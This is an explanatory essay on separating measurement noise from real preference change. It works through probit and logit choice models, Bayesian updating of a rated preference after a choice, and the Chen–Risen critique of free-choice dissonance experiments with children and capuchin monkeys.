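# Inferring preferences from choices when earlier measurements were noisy

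## What does it mean to measure a preference with noise?

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so psychologists, economists and the engineers who train AI systems on human judgements infer it from how people rate things and which things they pick when they can't have everything. Both ratings and choices contain error. When a person's ratings and a later choice disagree, researchers have to decide how much of the disagreement is error and how much is a real change in what the person wants.

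Suppose a woman rates a set of posters from 1 to 10 and gives two of them, a Monet and a Kandinsky, a 7 each. She can take one home, and she chooses the Monet. An hour later she rates the posters again and gives the Monet an 8 and the Kandinsky a 6.

Perhaps choosing changed her preference. The best-known explanation is the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In this theory, the Kandinsky's good points and the Monet's bad points make her uncomfortable with her decision, and she eases the discomfort by coming to like the Monet more and the Kandinsky less. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, her preference shifts the same way because she learns what she likes by noticing what she picks. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call the phenomenon choice-induced preference change and say researchers have studied it for more than 60 years.

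Or perhaps she liked the Monet a little better all along. Her two 7s didn't reflect the difference, her choice did, and her second ratings happened to be closer to her actual preference. In that case, her preference didn't change between breakfast and lunch. Both explanations can also be true, since a choice can reveal one preference and alter the next, as Chen and Risen point out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). We can't tell from her answers alone which explanation is right, or whether both are.

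### A model of ratings and choices

The second explanation relies on a rating "missing" something, and that needs a definition. Call the amount a person values an option at a given time her true preference for it, and write it as a number, u, which economists call utility. Her rating is what she reports, either as a score or as a place in a ranking. Rating noise is the part of the rating that doesn't come from her true preference and varies from one occasion to the next. She may have rushed, or not looked at the print properly. In symbols, with e for the noise:

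rating = u + e, where e averages zero

Because the noise averages zero, her scores for the Monet would average out to u if she could rate it a thousand times with no memory of the earlier ratings. A habit of scoring everything a point too high is a different sort of error, because it repeats every time, and it cancels when she compares posters. Real rating scales also add rounding error. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose momentary liking varied around a fixed true preference and who reported it to the nearest whole point. On such a scale, posters worth 6.6 and 7.3 both get a 7 even without noise.

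Choices have noise of their own, the randomness that sometimes makes a person take the option she prefers less. The usual way to write this gives each option a fresh error, n, at the moment of choice:

she takes the Monet if u(Monet) + n(Monet) > u(Kandinsky) + n(Kandinsky)

Economists call this a random-utility model. To get probabilities out of it, they have to say what the errors look like, and two answers dominate. In the probit version, which goes back to Louis Leon Thurstone's work in the 1920s, the errors follow the normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve. If they are independent and each has standard deviation σ, then

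P(Monet) = Φ( (u(Monet) − u(Kandinsky)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The logit version, which Duncan Luce developed in psychology and Daniel McFadden in economics, has independent errors from a slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, so the formula needs no table:

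P(Monet) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(u(Monet) − u(Kandinsky)) / s ))

with s setting the amount of noise. Both versions give 50 per cent when the two true preferences are equal, and near certainty when they are far apart. In between they hardly differ. Let the probit errors have a standard deviation of one rating point, match the logit to the same overall noise, and put the Monet one point ahead: the probit has her taking it 76 per cent of the time and the logit 78. They part company over blunders. With the Monet six points ahead, she takes the wrong poster about once in 90,000 choices under the probit and once in 2,200 under the logit.

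A cruder rule is enough for some purposes. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi use one in which a person picks the less-liked option with a fixed small probability, however large the difference in liking, and picks either with equal probability when she likes both equally. Chen and Risen's argument needs even weaker assumptions, which are hard to dispute. It requires only that people choose the option they prefer more than half the time and that ratings are informative but imperfect.

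The idea of a true preference is easier to object to. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* notes that for things like pain or quality of life, it is difficult even to imagine a true value as one specific number. A common solution is to treat the average of many repeated measurements as the truth, but then the truth depends partly on how the researcher repeats them. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) avoids the problem by dropping the true ranking. In its model, a participant has some probability of producing each possible ordering of the objects (about 1.3 trillion orderings for fifteen objects) and draws a new ordering each time she is asked. Her preferences are stable if those probabilities stay the same. This is more general than a fixed number plus noise, and it gives "stable preferences" a meaning even for a reader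 who doubts that anyone likes a painting by an exact amount. Most of the literature still uses the fixed number because it is easier to calculate with.

### Regression to the mean

Noise causes regression to the mean, even when no choice is involved. People who get an extreme score on a noisy measurement tend to get a less extreme one the next time.

Troy (2020) gives a good example from medicine in *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*. In a hypothetical population, 1,000,000 patients have a true quality-of-life score of 50, 10,000 have a true score of 60 and 100 have a true score of 70, with the same pattern below 50. A questionnaire measures the score correctly 98 per cent of the time, ten points too high 1 per cent of the time and ten points too low 1 per cent of the time.

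The people who scored 60 are 9,800 whose true score is 60, 10,000 whose true score is 50, and one whose true score is 70. The 10,000 are the 1 per cent of the million people with a true score of 50 who came out ten points too high. The average true score in this group is about 55. If they all take the questionnaire again, the new errors average zero, so their average score falls from 60 to about 55, although nobody's true score has changed.

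That 55 is a conditional expectation, which is the average of some quantity among the cases that meet a condition. Here it is the average true score among people whose observed score is 60. Reversing the condition gives a different average. People whose true score is 60 have an average observed score of 60, because the errors cancel. An unbiased measurement guarantees this result, but it doesn't guarantee that people with an observed score of 60 have an average true score of 60.

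Classical test theory, the standard theory of psychological testing, has a formula for the second quantity, which Schmukle (2025) sets out in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*:

expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences. The best estimate of a true score is the observed score when reliability is 1, and the mean when reliability is 0. Suppose the woman's ratings average 5 across all her posters and have a reliability of 0.5. Then a poster she rated 7 has an expected true preference of 6, halfway between her rating and the average.

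Gaps between the ratings of two options also regress toward the mean. Alós-Ferrer and Shi work through a case in which one option has a true value from 1 to 3, the other has a true value from 2 to 4, and a rating is never off by more than a point. If someone rates the first option 0 and the second 5, the true values must be 1 and 4, because the first rating is a point too low and the second a point too high. The expected gap between the next two ratings is therefore 3, down from 5.

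The woman in the example rated both the Monet and the Kandinsky 7. Given only these ratings, the expected true preference is 6 for each, and there is no reason to expect either to come out ahead on a second rating. Izuma and Murayama make the same point about two items picked at random from those with equal ratings. But her choice of the Monet is further evidence. Among women who rate the two posters equally and then take the Monet, more will truly prefer the Monet than the Kandinsky. The Monet's expected true preference is therefore higher, and on average their second ratings will favour it. The size of the difference depends on how noisy the ratings and the choices are.

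### Three reasons for two ratings to disagree

When the woman moves the Monet from 7 to 8, there are three things that could be behind it. Her first rating may have been too low: the Monet was worth 8 to her all along. Her second rating may be too high, and the Monet is still worth 7. Or she really does like it more than she did an hour ago. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* splits up the scores of people tested before and after brain stimulation in the same way:

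second rating − first rating = real change + second error − first error

Any mixture of the three that adds up to one point fits what she reported.

Regression to the mean occurs because the first error has a minus sign in front of it. A first rating that is too low by chance makes the preference appear to rise afterward, and one that is too high makes it appear to fall. People remember their earlier answers, so we can't rely on averaging many ratings before and many after to remove both errors and leave the real change.

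Her choice of the Monet is evidence about one term in the formula, the error in her first ratings, even though the choice itself doesn't appear there. The choice makes it more likely that she first rated the Monet too low and the Kandinsky too high. Both errors would shift her second ratings in the direction of her choice, even if the real change were zero.

### The free-choice experiment

The woman with the posters went through a small version of the free-choice experiment, the standard way to study how choosing affects preferences. Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, published the first one in 1956. The experiment has three steps.

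1. Participants rate or rank a set of options.
2. They choose between two of those options.
3. They rate or rank the whole set again.

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm showed each of 225 University of Minnesota students eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. Each student marked how desirable she found every article on a line with eight labelled points. She then chose one of two articles as payment, and Brehm boxed it and put it with her belongings so that she would believe it was hers. For the second rating, the articles were out of sight, and Brehm handed her the scales one at a time to make her first answers harder to remember.

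He also told each student that the two articles on offer were a random pair, but he had picked them using her first ratings. One was always something she had rated fairly high, and the other was something she had rated either nearly as high or two or three points lower. Later experimenters also used first ratings or rankings to pick the pairs. The distance between the two options in the first rating or ranking is the initial gap, D, and the experimenter decides in advance which values of D to use. The two posters had a D of 0. In a ranking, where ties are impossible, experimenters commonly offer each person the items she has just ranked 7th and 9th out of fifteen, which gives a D of 2.

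When D is above zero, a participant can choose the option she rated higher, which Selinger and Tapp call the consistent choice, or the one she rated lower, which is a reversal. Chen and Risen list four possible explanations for a reversal. The first ranking may have been inaccurate, or the choice may have been a mistake. She may have been indifferent, so that both the ranking and the choice were due to noise. Or she may really have changed her mind between the two steps, before the choice could influence her preference.

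The quantity that experimenters calculate at the end is the spread: how far the chosen option rises plus how far the rejected option falls.

spread = (second rating of chosen − second rating of rejected) − (first rating of chosen − first rating of rejected)

For the posters, the spread is (8 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 2. In a ranking, if the chosen item rises from 7th to 5th after the choice and the rejected item falls from 9th to 11th, the spread is 4.

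The same four ratings can give a positive or negative spread in this formula, depending on which item the person chose. Suppose a man rates one poster 7 and another 5, chooses one, and later rates both 6. If he chose the first poster, his spread is (6 − 6) − (7 − 5) = −2, and he seems to like his choice less than before. If he chose the second, his spread is (6 − 6) − (5 − 7) = +2, and he seems to like it more.

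Brehm knew that his ratings were imperfect and that some of the change between them would be regression to the mean. He estimated the size of that regression from the articles that were not part of a student's choice, and subtracted it. This was a careful correction for 1956, but it predicted each second rating from the first rating alone and ignored what the choice had revealed about the student's preferences. Chen and Risen based their critique on this omission half a century later.

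## How much does a later choice reveal about a preference already rated?

How much Brehm's omission matters depends on how far a choice should shift our estimate of a preference that someone has already rated. We can calculate that shift with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The algebra is short if everything follows a bell curve.

### The model for a pair of options

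For a choice between two posters, only the difference in liking matters. Let δ be how much the woman truly likes the Monet minus how much she truly likes the Kandinsky. We never see δ, but we see her first ratings and her later choice, which both depend on it. Let d be the initial gap between her ratings with a sign attached, so d is +1 if she rated the Monet a point higher and −1 if she rated it a point lower.

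d = δ + rating error

she takes the Monet if δ + choice error > 0

Both errors are normal and average zero. Before any ratings come in, δ is also normal with an average of zero, which means we have no reason to expect either poster to be ahead. Three variances complete the model:

- τ² (tau squared) is the variance of δ, or how widely true differences vary before anyone rates anything.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the rating error in d.
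- ω² (omega squared) is the variance of the choice error.

Each error is the difference between two smaller errors, one for each poster. Therefore, ω here replaces σ√2 from the earlier probit formula, and σ now refers to the ratings.

### After the ratings

Given d alone, δ still follows a bell curve, with mean m and variance v:

m = d × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

v = τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction in the first line is the reliability from classical test theory, applied to a difference. It shrinks the observed gap, d, toward zero. The second line gives the remaining uncertainty about δ, which doesn't depend on d, so we are just as unsure about δ if she gave the posters the same rating as if she rated them four points apart.

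Suppose τ² and σ² are both 1. Then half the variation in rated differences comes from true differences, m is half of d, and v is 0.5. If she rated the Monet one point above the Kandinsky, we expect a true difference of half a point.

### Adding the choice

Call δ plus the choice error her leaning at the moment of choice. Given the ratings, her leaning is normal with mean m and variance v + ω². Write s for the standard deviation, so that

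s = √(v + ω²)

If she told us her leaning as a number, we would treat it as one more noisy measurement of δ. We would move our estimate of δ by v/s² times the difference between her number and m, the value we expected. This fraction is large if most of our uncertainty about her leaning comes from not knowing what she likes, rather than from choice noise.

But she only picks a poster, so we learn whether her leaning was above zero and nothing else. The best we can do is to average over all the leanings that would have produced the same choice. If we cut a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s at zero and keep the upper part, the average of that part is m + s × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = m/s. Multiplying the excess over m by v/s² gives the revised estimate of δ:

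after she takes the higher-rated poster: m + (v/s) × φ(z) / Φ(z)

after a reversal: m − (v/s) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

z is the number of standard deviations by which the expected leaning exceeds zero. Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve below z, is the probability that she takes the higher-rated poster, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is small when we were nearly sure she would take that poster. If she takes the lower-rated one instead, the denominator is the small probability of that choice, so the shift is large.

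These formulas are standard in machine learning. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the same Φ(z) to predict pairwise choices, with the choice noise scaled to 1. *Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (2013) builds its higher-order formulas for this kind of update from the same z and ratio.

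Now let ω² be 0.5, so that choices are less noisy than ratings. Since v = 0.5, s equals 1. The table gives the results when she rated the Monet d points above the Kandinsky.

| Initial gap d | Expected δ from ratings alone | Chance she takes the Monet | Expected δ if she takes the Monet | Expected δ if she takes the Kandinsky | Average variance after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.34 |
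| 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 84% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 93% | 1.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 98% | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The top row shows the woman who rated both posters 7. When she takes the Monet, the expected difference goes from zero to 0.40 in the Monet's favour, although her preference has not changed. The probability that she really prefers the Monet rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent is the probability that she prefers the Kandinsky and took the Monet because of choice noise.

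The second row fits an example from Chen and Risen. Jane and John both rank one item 7th and another 9th, but Jane then chooses the 7th-ranked item and John chooses the 9th. Chen and Risen decline to say which item John really prefers. Their argument requires only that his preference for the 7th-ranked item is probably weaker than Jane's. If we treat their rankings as a rated gap of one point, the expected difference is 0.75 for Jane and −0.07 for John. John's ranking and choice almost cancel out, so the probability that he prefers the item he chose is only about 54 per cent.

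In this example, a choice that reverses the ratings outweighs them only when the gap between them is below about 1.2 points. If the woman rated the Monet two points higher and then took the Kandinsky, we should still expect her to prefer the Monet, by 0.24. An analyst who assumes that people always prefer what they chose will be wrong about reversals where the gap was larger.

The two possible estimates after the choice, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the estimate before it. At d = 1, a 69 per cent chance of 0.75 and a 31 per cent chance of −0.07 average to the original 0.50. If the average were higher or lower, we could predict which way the choice would move our estimate on average, and should have adjusted it already.

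The formulas don't depend on when the choice happens. Chen and Risen describe a friend, Beth, who ranks Rocky Road ice cream 7th and Chocolate Chip 9th, and whose true preferences stay fixed. Someone has to guess whether Chocolate Chip will move up or down when she ranks the flavours again. If he knew she would pick Chocolate Chip later that day, he would guess up. Her choice can't have caused the change in ranking, because it comes after the second ranking, but it is still evidence about what she likes.

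### The shape of the remaining uncertainty

The choice also makes the curve for δ lopsided, with a longer tail on the side of the chosen poster. When the woman takes the Monet, large negative values of δ become very unlikely, while large positive values remain about as plausible relative to one another as they were before. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) shows that a normal starting belief combined with a probit response always gives a curve from the unified skew-normal family. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) extends the result to data that mix numeric readings with pairwise choices, so it covers a rating followed by a choice as a special case.

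In the worked example the skew is slight, so a bell curve with the right mean and variance would be a good approximation. The skew matters more when choices have very little noise. Benavoli and colleagues tested a case with a noise variance of 0.001 and a prior variance of 1, using numeric readings for one half of a curve and only 30 comparisons for the other. The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut that assumes a bell curve, agreed with the exact answer where there were numeric readings but put the mean far too low where there were only comparisons.

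### Close pairs are the most informative

The last column of the table shows how much we learn from the choice. Before the choice, the variance of δ is 0.50 in every row. A choice between posters with equal ratings cuts it to 0.34. With a gap of two points, the variance falls on average only to 0.39, and with a gap of four points, only to 0.47.

We learn little from most easy choices because we can predict them. At d = 4 she takes the Monet 98 per cent of the time, which moves our estimate only from 2.00 to 2.03. We would learn a great deal from a reversal, but reversals occur in about one case in 44. At d = 0 both outcomes are equally likely, and either one moves the estimate by 0.40.

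Izuma and Murayama's simulations of people with fixed preferences show the same contrast. The simulated choices predicted a clear difference in the second ratings when two items had the same first rating, but the second ratings hardly changed when the first ratings were more than two points apart.

Houlsby and colleagues measure in bits how much a choice reveals about a preference, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. They take our total uncertainty about which option she will pick and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if we knew her true preference exactly. With the figures used here, a choice gives about 0.28 bits at d = 0, 0.18 at d = 2 and 0.05 at d = 4.

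The subtraction is there because a choice can be unpredictable without being informative. If we already knew that a man liked two posters equally, his choice between them would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, and we would learn nothing about his preference from it. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods that select only for the least predictable answer can get stuck on questions of this kind. When two ratings are close, a choice is informative only if the ratings are noisy enough to hide a real difference.

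### A choice compared with a second rating

Instead of offering the woman a choice, we could ask her to rate both posters again. If the new ratings are as noisy as the old ones, with independent errors, they reduce the variance of δ from 0.50 to 0.33. The choice between equally rated posters reduced it to 0.34, so one choice is almost as informative as a second pair of ratings.

We learn this much from a single yes-or-no answer because I gave choices half the error variance of ratings, and because keeping only the sign of a number loses less information than one might think. If the woman could report her leaning as a number, with the same noise variance of 0.5, the variance of δ would fall by 0.25. Her choice reduces it by 0.16, about 64 per cent (2/π) of that amount.

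The same fraction applies to radio receivers. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (Stein, Kürzl and colleagues, 2014) compares a receiver that records a signal's full strength with one that records only whether the signal is above or below zero. For weak signals, the second receiver keeps 2/π of the information. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) gives the same figure for any normally distributed measurement reduced to "above" or "below", if the threshold is at the expected value. For a choice, the threshold is there only when m is zero, meaning the ratings are tied.

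So a choice has to be less noisy than a rating to make up for the lost 36 per cent. In the worked example, the choice reduces the variance as much as the second rating does if its noise variance, ω², is about 0.45. If ω² were 1, equal to the rating noise, the remaining variance would be 0.39 after the choice, compared with 0.33 after the second rating.

You can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, so one might argue that choices can't be less noisy than ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake.

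Direct comparisons were quicker and had fewer errors in all seven tasks. When people judged which of two distances between cities was longer, 17 per cent of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 46 per cent of those derived from numerical estimates. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6 and 18 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then comparing the scores.

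This only moderately supports the assumption about posters. Unlike preferences, distances and areas have correct answers. In the task closest to rating posters, people judged advertising taglines, and the gap was the smallest of the seven, 29 per cent against 31. Those figures measure how often people disagreed with one another, so they include real differences of opinion as well as noise. For preferences, I would trust the direction of the result more than the assumption that choices have exactly half the variance.

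### When the choice reveals nothing

The update contains the factor v/s, which shrinks toward zero when ratings are very accurate or choices are very noisy. If ratings are perfect, σ² and v are both zero, and the choice adds no information. With σ² at 0.1 instead of 1, a choice between equally rated posters shifts the expected difference by only 0.09. If choices are random, ω² is so large that v/s is close to zero. With ω² at 10, the shift is 0.12.

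A choice without any noise would shift the expected difference by 0.56 and cut the variance to 0.18. If the ratings carried no information but ω² stayed at 0.5, the shift would be 0.65, because the choice would be our only evidence.

In Izuma and Murayama's simulation, more choice noise always reduced the movement between the two ratings, as the formula predicts. More rating noise first increased the movement and then reduced it. They attribute the reduction to noise in the second round of ratings, which masks the true difference. In the normal model used here, second-round noise would average out, and the expected movement would keep growing with first-round noise. Their simulated people answered in whole points from 1 to 10, and I suspect the ends of that scale explain why their result differs from the model's.

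### The assumptions behind the figures

The calculation assumes that the rating error and the choice error are independent, as Benavoli and colleagues do when they multiply the probabilities of ratings and choices. This assumption fails if the woman misjudged the Kandinsky in bad light and then chose in the same light. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected difference after a choice between equally rated posters is 0.34 instead of 0.40. If exactly the same error enters both the rating and the choice, she always takes the poster she rated higher, so we learn nothing from her choice.

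It also assumes that δ stays the same from the rating to the choice. Chen and Risen make this assumption on purpose, to show that a choice is informative even when preferences don't change. If her preference drifts at random before she chooses, the drift acts as extra choice noise when we infer her preference at the time she rated the posters. A drift with a variance of 0.5 lowers the 0.40 to 0.33.

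Finally, the update requires knowing the noise levels. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which examines how much less noisy comparisons must be to give better estimates than scores, assumes that the noise in each is known or can be measured separately. A wrong value makes the update wrong. If we assume that ω² is 0.5 when it is really 2, we will put the expected difference at 0.40 when it should be 0.25.

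Choices between tied options won't expose this mistake, because they split evenly at any level of noise. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* explains more generally that a yes-or-no reading with its threshold at the expected value keeps most of the information about the mean but none about the width of the curve. But with an initial gap of one point, people should choose the higher-rated poster 69 per cent of the time if ω² is 0.5 and 62 per cent if it is 2. Close pairs are most informative about a preference but are the wrong ones for measuring the noise, so a researcher who needs both has to offer some unequal pairs as well.

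## Why did children and monkeys seem to dislike what they had rejected?

Choices between equally rated options reveal the most about preferences. Dissonance researchers also look for these choices, because a hard decision should cause the most discomfort. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) based the experiment in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance* on such ties. They tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys to find out whether people need years of experience, or a sophisticated sense of self, before they start to think less of what they turned down. They replaced the second round of ratings with a second choice.

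### Three stickers and three sweets

Thirty children matched foam stickers to a row of six faces, which ranged from a straight mouth to a large smile. The experimenter looked for sets of three stickers that a child had matched to the same face, and labelled the stickers in each set A, B and C at random. Each child had more than four sets on average. Half the children chose A or B to take home, and then chose between the sticker they had just rejected and C. The experimenter gave the other half A or B at random, and they then chose between the one they hadn't received and C.

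Let A be whichever sticker the child took or received first, and B the one left over. Egan and colleagues reasoned that B and C started out equal, so a child whose preferences hadn't changed should take each half the time. Children took B only 37 per cent of the time after choosing, compared with 53 per cent in the control condition. Egan and colleagues concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less.

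The six monkeys couldn't point to faces, so the experimenters timed how quickly each one came to fetch M&M's of different colours. They picked three colours with no significant difference in speed. C was always the one the monkey fetched most slowly, a cautious step that should have made C less likely to be chosen later. Each monkey chose once between A and B, then ten times between B and C. In the control condition, the experimenter closed one of two openings so that the monkey could reach only one of the first two sweets. The monkeys took C 60 per cent of the time after choosing and 38 per cent in the control condition.

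### The wrong baseline

In a 2008 working paper, the Yale economist M. Keith Chen argued that these results shouldn't be compared with 50 per cent. The Oslo economist Steinar Holden independently made the same objection that year. A child may like three stickers to different degrees even if she gave them all the same face, since a six-face scale can't show finer preferences. If she does, there are six possible orders of preference, each equally likely before she chooses.

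| True order, best first | Consistent with taking A over B? | Preferred out of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | B |
| A, C, B | yes | C |
| C, A, B | yes | C |
| B, A, C | no | B |
| B, C, A | no | B |
| C, B, A | no | C |

C ranks above B in three of the six possible orders. When the child takes A over B, she rules out the last three rows, and C ranks above B in two of the three that remain. A child whose preferences never change should therefore take B over C about a third of the time, and the children took it 37 per cent of the time.

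In the control condition, an experimenter hands over a sticker at random. This reveals nothing about the child's preferences, so all six orders are still possible and the baseline is 50 per cent. Stable preferences alone therefore predict a difference between the two groups of about the size that Egan and colleagues found. Chen and Risen conclude that these results can't show that children and monkeys devalue what they reject, though it may still happen.

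### The likeness to the Monty Hall problem

Tierney (2008), in *And Behind Door No. 1, a Fatal Flaw*, used the Monty Hall problem to introduce New York Times readers to the objection. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the other closed door. Most people stay with their first door, although, as Klein, Evans and colleagues (2012) point out, switching doubles their chance of winning.

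The child's choice can be compared to the Monty Hall problem, with her favourite of the three stickers in place of the car. Sticker C, which is left out of the first choice, corresponds to the contestant's door. B corresponds to the door the host opens, and A to the one he leaves shut. If the child always takes what she prefers and she takes A over B, A has a two-thirds chance of being her favourite, C has a one-third chance, and B has none. The odds for the car are the same, because in both cases someone with inside knowledge has chosen between two options, which changes the odds.

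But the contestant then chooses between the two closed doors, which correspond to A and C, whereas the child chooses between C and B, which corresponds to the open door with the goat. The figure of two-thirds for C over B comes from the full ranking of the stickers, and the puzzle has no such ranking because the two goats are worth the same.

The host also follows a strict rule never to reveal the car, so two-thirds is exact. Children don't always take the sticker they like more, so two-thirds is only an upper limit for a child with stable preferences. The car also stays in place throughout the game, whereas we are trying to find out whether the child's preference changed.

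### How reliable do the choices have to be?

To see how quickly choice noise lowers the baseline, suppose that every choice matches the child's true order with probability q. If her first choice matches it, C is above B in two of the three possible orders. If it doesn't, she really prefers B to A, and C is above B in only one of three. So the probability that she truly prefers C to B is

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

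Her second choice can go wrong too. She ends up with C either by preferring it and choosing correctly, or by preferring B and making a mistake:

P(takes C) = q(1 + q)/3 + (1 − q)(2 − q)/3 = (2 − 2q + 2q²)/3

| Probability q that a choice matches the true order | Chance that she takes C |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

Without any change in preference, q would have to be about 0.94 to produce the children's 63 per cent. The psychologists Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski based their reply to Chen on this kind of calculation. They accepted that choices reveal preferences, but argued that choices would have to match preferences implausibly often to explain the whole effect. Four-year-olds picking between stickers they have just rated the same might well choose the one they like less more than 6 per cent of the time.

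Chen and Risen (2009), in *Is choice a reliable predictor of choice*, answered that researchers should control for revealed preferences in the experiment instead of speculating about how large their role is. This answer is fair, though limited, because Sagarin and Skowronski had shown that the baseline is below 67 per cent, but it is still above 50 per cent for any q above 0.5, and Egan and colleagues had tested their result against 50 per cent.

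In a second reply, *In pursuit of the proper null*, Sagarin and Skowronski (2009) added that the list of six orders assumes transitivity, that is, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A child who judges one pair by colour and another by shape might break this rule. Violations push the baseline further towards 50 per cent. In the extreme case, each of the three pairwise preferences is an independent coin toss. Taking A over B then leaves four equally likely patterns: the three orders in the table and one circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. C beats B in two of the four.

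The figure of 0.94 makes Sagarin and Skowronski's case look stronger than it is, because a constant q treats every pair of stickers as equally easy to confuse. But mistakes should be most common when a child hardly cares which of the two she gets. Those mistakes do little harm to the inference, because if she likes A and B almost equally, her second choice depends little on which one she rejected.

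The bell-curve model of choices between posters allows for this. Let R be the share of the variation in her leanings between random pairs that comes from real differences in liking, with the rest being choice noise. Then

P(takes C) = 1/2 + arcsin(R/2)/π

P(a choice between two random stickers is correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

When R is 1, these give 67 and 100 per cent. When R is 0.79, they give 63 and 85 per cent. So stable preferences could produce the children's result even if the children picked the sticker they liked less 15 per cent of the time. With a constant q, the same error rate would give only 58 per cent. An accuracy of 85 per cent is still fairly high for stickers with equal ratings, but it is much more plausible than 94 per cent.

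The children's data can't settle the matter anyway. Only 15 children made the first choice, and the published test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for C of roughly 51 to 75 per cent. That interval includes the baseline for every q from about 0.61 to 1. If q were 0.8, the children would have exceeded the baseline by 7 points, little more than one standard error.

### The monkeys are harder to explain away

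Chen's argument fits the monkeys less well. A monkey that always followed a fixed order of preference among the colours would take the same colour in all ten of its choices between B and C. These monkeys clearly didn't, because their individual scores averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points, judging from the published statistics. Each monkey made 20 such choices over two sessions, so its score typically differed from the average by less than one choice.

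If the monkeys' choices were always this close to a coin toss, we could infer very little from a single initial choice. With a q of 0.6, the baseline for C is 51 per cent. But 20 independent choices per monkey should have produced more variation than this, with a standard deviation of around 11 percentage points. Perhaps the monkeys liked to alternate between colours, in which case the first choice revealed more than the later ones suggest.

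The order of the sessions gives a better reason to doubt that stable preferences explain everything. Each monkey's first control session came two months after its first choice session and used the same three colours. The experimenter gave the monkey the colour it had chosen before, so it again chose between B and C. If the earlier choice had simply revealed a lasting preference for C over B, the monkey should have favoured C again. But the monkeys took C only 38 per cent of the time across the control sessions, and Egan and colleagues found no significant difference between the earlier and later pairs of sessions.

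However, 38 per cent is also well below 50, which dissonance theory doesn't predict for monkeys that made no choice. Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys thought the experimenter was keeping the better sweet for herself. If so, more than half of the difference between 60 and 38 per cent is due to the attraction of the withheld sweet, and the control condition isn't a neutral comparison. Six monkeys are too few to determine how much of the rest is due to choosing.

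*The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance* (2010) applied the three-item design to Old World monkeys, chimpanzees, parrots and black bears. Testing more species doesn't solve the problem with the baseline, since any animal that partly follows its preferences will reveal them in its first choice.

### Asking the children which sticker they prefer

*Testing for Cognitive Dissonance* (Holden, 2008) reports an experiment in which 30 Norwegian four- and five-year-olds rated stickers on a scale of six faces. Before the first choice, the experimenter asked the children in the choice condition whether they liked the two stickers equally or liked one better. They said they liked one better in 79 per cent of cases, even though they had given both the same rating. This directly supports the premise of the objection.

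After making a first choice, children took C only 52 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent in the control condition, so Holden didn't reproduce the original effect. The 52 per cent was also significantly below the 67 per cent expected from his argument. Holden suspected that the children chose fairly arbitrarily between stickers they liked almost equally.

An extra test in the same study supports him. All 30 children made the same two choices with stickers they hadn't rated, which differed much more in attractiveness. They took C 68 per cent of the time, almost exactly what the six orders predict. It seems that young children's choices do follow a stable order when the differences are large, and that no single value of q fits both kinds of sticker.

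Holden (2009), in *How Prevalent is Post-Decision Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 43 children and asked before both choices whether they liked the two stickers equally. In 223 cases, the child preferred one sticker each time. The children chose C in 64.6 per cent of these cases (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 71), so Holden saw no sign that choosing had lowered the value of B. In another 86 cases, the child said at the first choice that she liked both stickers equally. The baseline for these cases should be 50 per cent, and the children chose C in 60.5 per cent of them (p = 0.052).

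Neither baseline is secure. Holden himself points out that a child may say "equally" when she has a slight preference, and the right baseline for the 86 cases would then be between 50 and 67 per cent.

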